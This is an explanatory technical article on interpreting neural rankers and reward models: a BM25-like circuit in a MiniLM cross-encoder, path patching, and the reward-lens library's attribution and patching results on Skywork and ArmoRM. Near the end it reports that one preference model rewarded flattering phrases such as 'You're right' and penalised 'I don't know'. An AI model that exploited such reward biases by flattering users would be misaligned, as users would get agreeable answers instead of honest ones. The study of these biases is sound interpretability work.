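Search systems often work in two stages. A fast method fetches some candidate documents, and a slower, more accurate model puts them in order. A common choice for the first stage is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a document $d$ for a query $q$ by counting words:

$$\sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{\text{TF}(t,d)\,(k_1 + 1)}{\text{TF}(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

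The term frequency, $\text{TF}(t,d)$, is the number of times the query term $t$ occurs in the document. The inverse document frequency, $\text{IDF}(t)$, is higher when fewer documents contain the term, so "Wellesley" counts for more than "where". The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly repetition stops helping. With $k_1 = 1$ and a document of average length, one, two and three occurrences give a fraction of 1, 1.33 and 1.5, and it stays below 2 however often the term occurs. The constant $b$ controls the penalty for length, which depends on the document's length, $|d|$, relative to the average, avgdl. With $b = 0.5$, one occurrence in a document of twice the average length gives 0.8 instead of 1.

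The second stage often uses a cross-encoder, a transformer that reads the query and the document together as one text, so its attention heads can link words in one to words in the other. In *Pathway to Relevance*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) investigated whether a cross-encoder trained on web searches had learned something like BM25. Their model, a version of MiniLM, has 12 layers and computes one relevance score from the hidden state of a classification token. Its output head contains a tanh, so direct attribution can't be exact, but patching is still possible.

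To build inputs, the researchers used retrieval axioms, which are formal rules that a good ranker should follow. One axiom is that a document with more occurrences of a query term should rank higher. Starting from 10,000 pairs of queries and documents, Lu and colleagues made altered documents that each tested one axiom:

- For exact matches, they added a query term to the end of the document. "Quebec is a small city in Canada" became "Quebec is a small city in Canada. Quebec."
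- For matches in meaning, they added a related word instead, such as "Toronto".
- For repetition, they wrote five sentences that referred to the term by a pronoun, then replaced the pronouns with the term one at a time.
- For length, they added up to five irrelevant sentences.

Rarity has its own axiom, but they studied it in the model's weights instead.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching measures a component's total effect, by whatever route it reaches the output. Suppose that replacing the output of attention head A raises the score by 3. Patching can't tell whether A acts on the score directly or through a later attention head B. Path patching separates the routes by choosing a sender and a receiver and measuring only what passes directly between them. It takes four runs:

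1. Run the model on the original document and store all activations.
2. Run it on the altered document and store all activations.
3. Run it on the original document again, but give the sender its activation from the altered document. Hold every other component at its original value, except the receiver, which the model recomputes. Store the receiver's new activation.
4. Run the model on the original document with the receiver's new activation in place, let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the score.

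If A has a total effect of 3 on the score, with 1 coming directly and 2 passing through B, path patching gives 1 when the receiver is the score and 2 when the receiver is B.

Lu and colleagues worked backwards from the score. They first took the score as the receiver and tested every attention head as a sender, using 2,000 document pairs. They then made the heads with the largest effects the receivers for the next round, and repeated this until they reached the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's starting vector.

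### The circuit

The table shows what they found. Each attention head has a layer number and a position within the layer, both counted from zero.

| Part of the model | Location | What it does | Counterpart in BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching attention heads | 13 attention heads in layers 0 to 8 | Link query tokens to identical or similar tokens in the document | Term frequency |
| Query-representation attention heads | 8.10 and 9.11 | Spread match information from rarer query terms to the other query tokens | None |
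| Rarity signal | Embedding matrix | Holds one value per vocabulary token | Inverse document frequency |
| Relevance-scoring attention heads | 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10 | Collect match information from the query tokens into the classification token | Sum weighted by rarity |

The four relevance-scoring attention heads had the largest direct effects on the score. Exact matches had larger effects than matches in meaning, but the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.99 across all attention heads, so the last steps of the computation treat the two kinds of match almost alike.

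The relevance-scoring attention heads attend to query tokens of different rarity. In the paper's first version, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025), the correlation between a query token's rarity and the classification token's attention to it was 0.88 for head 10.1, 0.78 for 10.4, 0.80 for 10.7 and only 0.21 for 10.10, which attends mainly to common words.

In the two query-representation attention heads, all query tokens attend mostly to one or two of the rarer ones. The correlations between attention and rarity are 0.78 and 0.83. BM25 has no similar mechanism because it scores each query term separately.

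The 13 matching attention heads supply the match information. Their attention from a query token to a document token had an average correlation of 0.50 with the similarity of the two tokens' starting vectors, compared with 0.13 for other heads. Adding up a query token's attention over the document therefore gives a soft term frequency, in which near-synonyms count partially. When Lu and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with their averages, the mean score fell from 5.1 to −4.4 for documents with an added exact match and from −2.0 to −4.6 for documents with an added related word.

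Attention to a term rose sharply at its first occurrence and only slightly with further ones, as BM25's treatment of repetition would predict. The evidence on length is weaker because attention falls as irrelevant sentences accumulate according to the paper's main text, but rises according to its appendix, even though the relevance score falls.

### The rarity signal

To find rarity in the embedding matrix $W_E$, Lu and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of size:

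$$W_E = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $u_i$ has one entry per vocabulary token, $v_i$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and $\sigma_i$ is the pattern's strength. The strongest pattern's $u$ had a correlation of −0.71 with the tokens' inverse document frequency in the training data. The minus sign is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged.

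The researchers edited the signal to test whether the model uses it, which a correlation can't show. For the query "computer science department number", they made one document that repeated "computer" and another that repeated "science". Changing the entry for "computer" to make the word seem rarer raised the first document's score more than the second's. On average over many such queries, larger edits had larger effects, and edits in the other direction mostly lowered the score. Attention head 10.1 also moved its attention towards words that the edit made seem rarer.

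The same edit can make a ranker harder to manipulate. Lu and colleagues collected 17,537 cases in which inserting an offensive word into a document raised its relevance score. The edit, which made the word seem common, put the altered document below the clean one in 80.4% of these cases. One strong edit lowered nDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality where 1 is a perfect order, by only 1.4%.

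### Testing the formula

The circuit suggests that the model weights soft matches by rarity and adds them up. Lu and colleagues tested this by predicting the cross-encoder's scores with a linear regression. For query token $i$, let $\rho_i$ be its rarity value from the embedding matrix (with the sign reversed) and $m_i$ its match score, a weighted sum of its attention to the document in the 13 matching attention heads. The formula is

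$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\beta_{1i}\,\rho_i + \beta_{2i}\,m_i + \beta_{3i}\,\rho_i m_i\right)$$

where the regression fits the coefficients $\beta$ and the weights inside $m_i$. The last term is the one that resembles BM25.

On held-out queries of up to five tokens, the regression's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's scores. The correlation for BM25 itself, with $k_1$ and $b$ tuned, was 0.42. Squaring the correlations shows that the regression accounts for about 67% of the variation in the model's scores and BM25 for about 18%.

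The researchers repeated the test on 12 other search datasets, with queries of up to 22 tokens, and found a median correlation of 0.84. Because they fitted new coefficients for each query length on the new data, the result shows that the same ingredients predict scores on other datasets, but it doesn't show that one fixed formula would work for all of them.

The formula was less successful at ranking documents. Its average nDCG over the top ten documents was 0.45, compared with 0.51 for the cross-encoder. Lu and colleagues describe this as 88% alignment, but a regression on random features scored 0.35, so the formula recovered a little under two-thirds of the cross-encoder's advantage over that baseline. BM25 scored 0.53, so it ranked documents better than the formula did, although the formula explains the cross-encoder's scores better.

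A good fit also does not show how much the product $\rho_i m_i$ contributes, because rarity and match scores are also included separately. Lu and colleagues note that the model may implement another ranking formula with similar components, and that their analysis left out the MLPs.

### Other cross-encoders

In a larger study, *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) found support for much of the circuit, but also found that other cross-encoders finish the computation differently. They examined MiniLM and the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of MonoBERT on ten datasets, six of them from outside the models' training domain.

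They used integrated gradients instead of patching. This method moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to the real text and adds up how much each component's changes affect the output. The output was the score of a relevant document minus that of an irrelevant one for the same query, with the difference passed through a sigmoid. Eight of the ten most important attention heads in MiniLM were among the 13 matching heads that Lu and colleagues had found. Ten heads picked at random from the model's 144 would include about one of those 13.

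The steps also occur in the same order in all three models. Queries and documents exchange information in the early and middle layers, relevance information then collects in the query tokens, and the classification token receives it in the last few layers. Vast and colleagues report that attention heads for exact matches tend to come earlier than those for matches in meaning.

They also used the output head as a lens, applying it to the classification token at each layer. In MiniLM, relevant and irrelevant documents got nearly the same probability up to layer 7, and in the larger MonoBERT up to layer 18. In the smaller MonoBERT, the probabilities separated from about layer 3. The researchers treat these probabilities as a rough guide, because the output head was never trained on earlier layers.

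The models differ most in the final stage. MiniLM refines the relevance information in its query and document tokens before passing it on. The larger MonoBERT moves less processed information into the classification token and refines it there over several layers. The smaller MonoBERT does some of both. Vast and colleagues did not fit a BM25-like formula to either MonoBERT model, so there is no evidence yet that the formula describes models other than MiniLM.

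Most surprisingly, they suggest that MiniLM may detect signs of irrelevance rather than relevance. When they blocked all attention except the classification token's attention to itself and gradually increased that weight, the predicted relevance rose, even though the document was unrelated to the query. This test used a single query and document, but some of MiniLM's attention heads also link the query and document more strongly when the document is irrelevant.

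The suggestion may be consistent with the circuit, because counting matches and counting missing matches can produce the same ranking. Disabling the matching attention heads made scores strongly negative, as expected if query tokens without a match count against the document.

In a shorter study, *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, the same group (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2025) blocked attention between parts of the input in MonoBERT. Stopping the classification token from attending to the query lowered nDCG only from 0.81 to 0.79, and stopping it from attending to the document left nDCG at 0.81. Blocking everything it attends to lowered nDCG to 0.48, the level of a random order. Information evidently reaches the token by several routes, so a test that blocks only one at a time can make each look unimportant.

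### Encoders that read the query and document separately

An embedding model encodes the query and the document separately, and the dot product of the two vectors is the score. *MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that extends the tools of TransformerLens to both embedding models and cross-encoders. Patching measures the change in the relevance logit for a cross-encoder and the change in the dot product for an embedding model. The library pads the original document to the length of the altered one so that each token's activation has a counterpart at the same position.

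Parry and colleagues added query terms to the documents in 1,000 query-document pairs and patched each attention head. In the cross-encoder, several heads responded consistently, most of them in the final layers. In the separate encoder, the effect was spread across heads and none stood out. They find this unsurprising because that model processes the query and the document separately. Its document encoder can register that a word occurs twice but has no information about whether the query contains it.

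The contrast is preliminary, and separate encoders may also have specialised parts. Vast and colleagues cite earlier patching work that found attention heads for repeated words in one such model, TAS-B. But these models compare a query with a document only in the dot product, so a full explanation has to break down the similarity score itself.

### Why the circuit was traceable

Because MiniLM outputs a single score, Lu and colleagues did not have to choose between classes. Both documents in each pair had the same query, so any constant that the model adds for a query cancelled out. The axioms predicted the direction of each change, and the altered documents differed in one known respect, so the researchers could tell what kind of information they were tracing.

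The researchers then used BM25 to identify specific quantities to look for, such as word rarity, and as a benchmark for their own formula. But pairs that add matching words can reveal only the parts of the model that respond to matching words. Some of the third of the variation that the formula misses may come from world knowledge the model acquired in earlier training, which these pairs would not expose.

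Reward models meet only some of these conditions. They return one score, and a researcher can write pairs of answers that differ in a single respect, such as an added apology. But there is no established formula for the quality of an answer, so researchers have no equivalent of BM25 to test a proposed circuit against.

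## Reading a reward model along its output direction

A reward model has a fixed output direction, so researchers can measure how much each component writes along it, although they have no equivalent of BM25 to test a circuit against. Nadaf's library, reward-lens, uses this direction for its lens, direct attribution and patching. Nadaf tried the tools on two open reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork), which has one output direction, and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (ArmoRM), which combines 19 scores. In both models, a component's attribution poorly predicted the effect of replacing its output.

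### One term for each component

Preference data supports only comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so we start from the difference in reward between a preferred answer and a rejected one, $\Delta = r^+ - r^-$. Let $c_i^+$ and $c_i^-$ be the vectors that component $i$ adds to the residual stream at the last token of each answer. If we leave normalisation aside,

$$\Delta = w \cdot (h^+ - h^-) = \sum_i w \cdot (c_i^+ - c_i^-)$$

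The constant $b$ cancels. The starting vectors also cancel if both answers end with the same end-of-text token. This leaves 64 terms for a model with 32 layers, one for each attention block and each MLP, and each term is that component's attribution.

The reward lens applies $w$ to the difference between the two hidden states after layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = w \cdot \left(h^{+(\ell)} - h^{-(\ell)}\right)$$

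The lens's value at a layer is the running total of the attributions up to that layer. If the layers of a three-layer model contribute 0.5, 1 and 4.5, the lens gives 0.5, 1.5 and 6. Nadaf records the first layer at which the lens reaches half of its final value, as a fraction of the model's depth. In this example, half is 3, and the lens first reaches it in the last layer.

Patching uses the same two answers. Nadaf's default mode, noising, copies a component's outputs from the rejected answer into the run on the preferred one and measures how far the reward falls. The swap covers every token position up to the length of the shorter text. In these models, the activations at each position don't depend on later tokens, so the activations for the shared prompt are identical in both runs and the swap only changes positions in the answer.

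### The final normalisation

Llama-based reward models normalise the final hidden state before they apply the output direction. Besides dividing $h$ by a measure of its size, $s(h)$, this step multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. With the gains in a vector $g$, and $\odot$ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, the reward is

$$r = w \cdot \frac{g \odot h}{s(h)} + b = \frac{(g \odot w) \cdot h}{s(h)} + b$$

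The gains $g$ are the same for every input, so they can be folded into the output direction $w$, but the divisor $s(h)$ can't be because it changes with each answer. The exact terms are therefore $(g \odot w) \cdot c_i / s(h)$.

Nadaf treats the normalisation as part of $w$ in the analysis but takes $w$ from the output head's weights. Leaving out the normalisation's gains can change which components look important. With $w = (1, 1)$ and gains $g = (2, 0.5)$, two components that write $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each have a dot product of 1 with $w$, but their real contributions are 2 and 0.5 before the normalisation's division. Nadaf says the library's tests check that the terms add up to the model's reward. They can only do so if they include the gains and the divisor, so the check is worth repeating on any new model.

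Researchers can also avoid the approximation by subtracting a component's vector from the final hidden state and recomputing the reward, as *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* did with logits. This doesn't require rerunning the layers.

### The preference appears late

Nadaf ran the lens on about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table shows the average depth at which the lens reached half its final value, the standard deviation of that depth across pairs, and the average size of the final difference.

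| Category | Pairs | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final difference | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 200 | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 200 | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 200 | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 95 | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

A depth of 0.90 is about the 29th of 32 layers. Nadaf reports that the depths hardly change if the lens applies the normalisation at every layer.

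ArmoRM's reward differences are much smaller mostly because they are on a different scale. Its developers, Wang, Xiong and colleagues, multiplied reward differences by a trainable factor before converting them to preference probabilities (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). The factor started at 100. If it stayed near that value, a difference of 0.08 corresponds to about 8 on Skywork's scale.

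Nadaf suggests that Skywork assembles its preferences in a single mechanism near the output. The lens can't establish this, because it only detects what lies along $w$. Earlier layers could already represent the preference in other directions. Training a probe on each layer to predict the preferred answer would show whether they do.

Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its multi-objective design, but the design can only have affected them through the directions that the output head uses. Wang and colleagues took ArmoRM's trunk from FsfairX, an ordinary reward model with one score, froze it, and fitted the 19 scores to its final hidden states by linear regression, so the layers never adapted to the 19 objectives. The lens also used the average of those directions rather than the one the model uses for a particular prompt. If that average is a poor match, the lens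 curve may fluctuate and cross the halfway mark early by chance. FsfairX would make a good control because it has the same trunk and the library supports it.

The attributions were also concentrated in the last layers. In both models, and in each of the three categories with 200 pairs, the last MLP was among the ten components with the largest attributions in at least 192 pairs. In Skywork, the MLP before it was in the top ten in at least 195 pairs per category. ArmoRM's other leading components varied more. For safety, the second most frequent was the MLP in layer 12 (counting from zero). Because the lens is the running total of the attributions, these results don't independently confirm its late rise.

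For any two categories, Skywork's lists of top ten components had at least nine in common, while ArmoRM's had six to eight. Nadaf concludes that Skywork uses the same circuit for every category. But Skywork's last layers may instead write large vectors for any input, which would produce similar lists even if the underlying computations differed.

### Concept directions and bias tests

Nadaf also constructed directions for six concepts. Each is the average difference between the hidden states of examples with and without the concept, scaled to length 1. Nadaf then added multiples of each direction, from −2 to 2, to the last token's hidden state and measured how fast the reward changed. The table compares this slope with the cosine between the concept direction and the output direction.

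| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Skywork: slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM: cosine | ArmoRM: slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.102 |
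| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.079 |

Skywork's reward changed in an almost perfectly straight line. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents a concept such as agreement as a direction. However, the library adds the vector at the final layer by default, where only the normalisation and the output head remain. Without normalisation, adding $\alpha v$ there changes the reward by

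$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) - w \cdot h = \alpha\, \lVert w \rVert \cos(v, w)$$

Every vector $v$ gives a straight line whose slope is a constant times the cosine, whether or not $v$ represents a concept. Dividing Skywork's slopes by the cosines always gives about 2.9, so the slopes add almost nothing to what the cosines already show. Adding the vectors at a middle layer would test whether later layers use the concepts.

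The cosines are also hard to interpret. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both directions point towards higher reward in Skywork. This is unlikely to be chance, because the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. Perhaps the examples that displayed each property were also better answers in some other way.

ArmoRM's slopes are about 1% of Skywork's, but much of the difference comes from the units. Multiplied by 100, ArmoRM's helpfulness slope is 0.79, compared with 0.85 for Skywork. ArmoRM's ratios vary more than twofold, as one would expect if the cosines were computed with a different direction from the one that produces the score.

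The library's tests for known biases compare pairs of answers that differ in one property, such as length or flattery. Nadaf reports the average change in reward divided by its standard deviation. Both models penalised flattering agreement with a false claim, with values of −5.82 for Skywork and −11.92 for ArmoRM. For a confident tone, the values were −2.08 and +2.40 respectively. Each value comes from only two pairs, and such small samples can easily produce large values. For example, if flattery lowered the reward by 5 in one pair and by 6 in the other, the value would be about −7.8. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs for each property.

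### Attribution and patching disagree

Nadaf compared the two methods on the first pair in three of the categories. For each pair, Nadaf ranked the 64 components by the size of their attribution and again by that of their patching effect. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
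| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs, in layers 31, 30 and 29, had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs, at 30.31 and 11.53, and the first attention block, at 6.09. For the correctness pair, attention blocks in layers 9, 11 and 14 had the largest effects, between 13 and 16.

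On the library's download page, Nadaf tells users to explore with the lens and attribution, then check important claims with patching. That is good advice, because attribution and patching answer different questions. But the low correlations don't necessarily measure how reliable attribution is.

### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is the change in the model's output when that component's contribution changes and every other component's output stays the same. Its total effect also includes how later components respond to the change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of a language model, shows that direct attribution measures the direct effect if the divisor in the final normalisation stays fixed. Patching measures the total effect.

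Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and $w = (1, 0)$. An early component writes $(0, 3)$ for the preferred answer and $(0, 1)$ for the rejected one. A late component reads the second coordinate and writes twice its value along the first, which gives $(6, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$. The rewards are 6 and 2, so $\Delta = 4$.

Attribution assigns 0 to the early component and 4 to the late component. If we patch the early component to write $(0, 1)$ while the model processes the preferred answer, the late component writes $(2, 0)$ and the reward falls from 6 to 2. The early component therefore has a total effect of 4 and a direct effect of 0. For the late component, both effects are 4. The direct effects add up to $\Delta$, but the total effects add up to 8 because patching counts the same pathway twice, once at each step.

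The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect. Suppose a third component writes 0 along $w$ when the first coordinate is 6, and 3 when it is 2. The rejected answer's reward is now 5. If we patch the late component, its contribution falls by 4, but the third component adds 3, so the reward falls only from 6 to 5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models (2024)* defines self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the component's direct effect. Here that is $-1 - (-4) = 3$.

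Attribution can also be high for a component that has no influence on the outcome. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution (2023)* found an attention head with high attributions on four prompts in a four-layer language model. Feeding that head unrelated text did not change its attributions, so it could not have been responding to the prompts. Comparing two answers removes this kind of error, because a component that writes the same vector for both contributes nothing to $\Delta$ (apart from the effect of different divisors).

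### Problems with the patching test

Differences between direct and total effects could explain the low correlations, but so could several features of the test.

Replacing the first MLP's output across a whole answer is close to replacing the answer. *Copy Suppression (2023)* notes that in GPT-2 Small, this output often matters more for predictions than the token's starting vector. If researchers replaced the entire residual stream after the first layer, every later layer would compute exactly what it does for the rejected answer, so the effect would equal $\Delta$ no matter which components mattered. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model (2026)* calls patching the residual stream at all positions uninformative for this reason, and patches only the last token before the model's choice.

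Swapping Skywork's first MLP also did more than exchange one answer for the other. Its effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average difference between helpfulness answers. The patched model combined starting vectors from one answer with MLP outputs from another, which probably left it in a state that no real text produces. Much of the effect may come from this mismatch.

Another problem is that the swap matches tokens by position. The twentieth token of one answer receives the activation from the twentieth token of the other, even if one is a verb and the other a comma. The last token matters most, because the model computes the reward there:

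- If the preferred answer is longer, the swap ends before its last token.
- If the preferred answer is shorter, its last token receives an activation from the middle of the rejected answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions (2026)* found that ordinary reward models give largely incoherent scores at such positions and meaningful ones only near the end of a text.

This could explain why the last MLP seemed to have no effect. Nadaf's explanation is that parallel pathways compensate for a missing late MLP. But no layer comes after the last MLP, so nothing can compensate for it except a change in the normalisation. If its attribution to the difference is 5.60, replacing its output at the last token should change the reward by roughly 5.60. An effect near zero suggests that the patch never reached that token. (If 5.60 is instead its contribution to the preferred answer alone, the MLP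 may have written nearly the same amount for both answers.)

Better-matched inputs would avoid most of these problems. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends replacing a few tokens with others so that the text keeps its length and structure. If the texts must differ in length, researchers can match corresponding parts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* matched section headings and option labels, and interpolated between them.

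The reward-lens library has a check for unusual activations, but its default threshold looks far too low. The check measures an activation's Mahalanobis distance from ordinary activations, which accounts for how much each dimension usually varies, and flags distances above 2. For normally distributed data with 4,096 dimensions, the typical distance is $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so the check would flag almost every ordinary activation. Nadaf reports no results from this check for these pairs.

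The test also used only noising. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and its reverse, denoising, are not symmetric. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce a high reward. Replacing one of them in the preferred answer changes nothing because the other still works, so noising would miss both. Denoising would find them, because copying either one into the rejected answer raises that answer's reward fully.

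The sample is also small. Each correlation covers 64 components on one pair of answers, so it is weak evidence about other pairs, as Nadaf acknowledges. Three of the six correlations have p-values below 0.05, but only Skywork's helpfulness result stays significant after a standard correction for six tests. Patching one pair took about 30 minutes, so 600 pairs would take 300 hours per model. The gradient approximation to patching takes much less compute, so a larger study could use it and check some pairs with exact patching.

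Depth alone could also produce a negative correlation, because late components tend to write more along $w$ and swapping an early component disturbs more of the computation that follows. Comparing only components from neighbouring layers would help to separate the two explanations. Path patching with the reward as the receiver tests attribution more directly, since it measures a component's direct effect on the reward.

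### Comparison with language models

Nadaf argues that attribution and patching disagree more in reward models than in language models, perhaps because other pathways can compensate more easily when there is a single output. Nadaf did not run the same test on a language model, so the paper does not show this. Studies of language models have found both similar disagreement and strong agreement.

McGrath and colleagues compared total and direct effects for every attention block and MLP in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects, as in Skywork. When the researchers replaced an attention block's output, a later attention block often contributed more, and late MLPs suppressed the answer less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost logit. The two measures agreed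 in the late layers, where few components remain to compensate. They disagreed in Skywork's last MLPs, which is another reason to suspect the patching test.

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) found the same division in a small Llama model. They changed one word in the instructions, such as "good student" to "bad student", and studied cases where this made the model answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Early MLPs and middle attention blocks had the largest total effects, but only MLPs near the end had direct effects. Patching the first MLP only at the changed word had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position, so the first MLP seems to encode the word for later layers to use.

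In contrast, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching (2026)* found strong agreement between direct attribution and the effect of removing individual attention heads. *Layer-wise Target Propagation (2026)* tested a different attribution method, which works backwards through the network, on all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its ranking of the heads had a 0.39 correlation with the ranking from patching. About 900 of the heads had negligible effects, so a little noise could reorder them. The same problem could affect correlations over all of a reward model's components.

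These studies used different components, inputs and methods, so their figures can't serve as a baseline for Skywork's −0.256. A fair comparison would use the same procedure and matched inputs on a reward model and the language model it came from, measuring a reward difference in the first and a logit difference in the second.

### Nineteen objectives and no single direction

ArmoRM was designed to make scores easier to explain by showing how much of a score comes from, for example, helpfulness and how much from length. Its output head first predicts 19 ratings, $r_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. A small network called the gate then takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt as input and gives each rating a weight, $g_k(x)$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

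Most of the ratings rise with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating, $r_v$, from each. They chose the multiples, $\lambda_k$, to remove the correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The score is

$$R = \sum_k g_k(x)\,(r_k - \lambda_k r_v)$$

and the output direction for prompt $x$ is

$$w(x) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,(w_k - \lambda_k w_v)$$

The verbosity rating's total coefficient is $g_v(x) - \sum_k g_k(x)\lambda_k$, which can be negative even though the gate's weights can't. Wang and colleagues give an example in the model's online documentation. For a request for synonyms of "beautiful", the three largest coefficients were 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for following instructions. (Whether the ratings measure what their names suggest is a separate question.)

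The average direction in Nadaf's library gives every rating a coefficient of 1/19, or about 0.053, so verbosity counts in an answer's favour, whereas for this prompt it counts against the answer. A difference in sign can reverse a preference. Suppose there are only two ratings, correctness and verbosity. A short answer has ratings of 0.7 and 0.2, and a long one has 0.6 and 0.9. With coefficients of 0.6 and −0.1, the short answer scores 0.40 and the long one 0.27. With equal coefficients of 0.5, the short answer scores 0.45 and the long one 0.75.

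ArmoRM's average correlation of −0.027 is even harder to interpret because the attribution used an average direction, which gives a score that the model never produces. If the patching effects came from the model's real score, the test compared attribution for one output with patching for another. If patching also used the average direction, neither result describes the model's real score.

The lens and attribution can still be exact for any one prompt, because the model returns the gate's weights with each score and a researcher can use them to compute $w(x)$ and substitute it for $w$. The same calculation can separate the objectives. Apart from normalisation, component $i$'s contribution through objective $k$ is its dot product with $w_k$, multiplied by that objective's coefficient. A 32-layer model has $65 \times 19 = 1{,}235$ of these terms for each answer. Summing the terms for one component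 gives its attribution, and summing the terms for one objective gives that objective's share of the score, apart from constants.

Results from different prompts are harder to combine because a component may write the same vector for two prompts but raise the score for one and lower it for the other. A sparse autoencoder feature has 19 dot products instead of one, and its effect on the score also depends on the prompt.

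The gate also creates a pathway that projection onto $w(x)$ doesn't capture. Swapping activations between two answers leaves the gate unchanged, because it reads only the prompt, which both answers share. Setting a component's output to zero throughout the text can change the prompt's hidden state, and with it the gate's weights. If the intervention changes the coefficients from $a_k$ to $a_k'$ and the ratings from $r_k$ to $r_k'$, the score changes by

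$$R' - R = \sum_k a_k\,(r_k' - r_k) + \sum_k (a_k' - a_k)\,r_k'$$

The first sum is the change in the ratings, weighted by the original coefficients. The second is the effect of reweighting the ratings, so a component can change the score through the gate even if it leaves all 19 ratings unchanged.

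## Features and words that move a reward

Attribution and patching can identify the components that produce a reward, but they don't show what in an answer those components respond to. To find out, researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to a reward model's hidden states, and have tried out words in its input and compared the scores.

### The direct effect of a feature

An SAE trained on the final hidden state approximates it as a sum of features. Putting that sum into the formula for the reward gives

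$$r = w \cdot h + b \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b$$

Setting feature $i$ to zero therefore lowers the reward by $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$, if we treat the final normalisation as a fixed rescaling. For example, a feature with strength $f_i = 3$ and dot product $w \cdot d_i = 0.5$ adds 1.5 to the reward.

Researchers usually train SAEs on earlier layers, where this formula, like direct attribution, misses any effect a feature has through later layers. The output head uses only the last token's hidden state, so a feature that is active on a web address in the middle of an answer has no direct effect on the reward and can affect it only through attention in later layers.

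The total effect of feature $i$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ is approximately

$$f_{i,t}\; d_i \cdot \frac{\partial r}{\partial h_t^{(\ell)}}$$

This is the gradient approximation to patching (often called attribution patching), applied to one feature instead of a whole component. After the last layer, the gradient at the last token is $w$, so the formula reduces to the direct effect.

### Features of an early preference model

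In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) trained SAEs on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, using 32,000 features per layer. The reward model was trained on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chat answers. From about 160,000 pairs of answers, the researchers kept the 2,000 whose rewards differed most and looked for the features responsible for the difference.

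They estimated every feature's effect with gradients, averaged over four steps for accuracy, and picked the 300 features with the largest estimates. They then set each of these to zero and ran the model again to measure the real change in reward. Testing all 32,000 features this way would have taken about 100 times as much compute.

One feature was active on "I don't know". Removing it raised the reward of one preferred answer from 4.79 to 6.02 but did not change the rejected answer's reward, because the feature was inactive there. Other features penalised URLs, with separate ones responding to "https", slashes and ".com". The model gave answers with made-up URLs a lower reward than an irrelevant fact about Paris.

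The model also rewarded politeness. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the correct answer about France's capital raised the reward, and so did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. The second addition raised the reward on four different factual questions.

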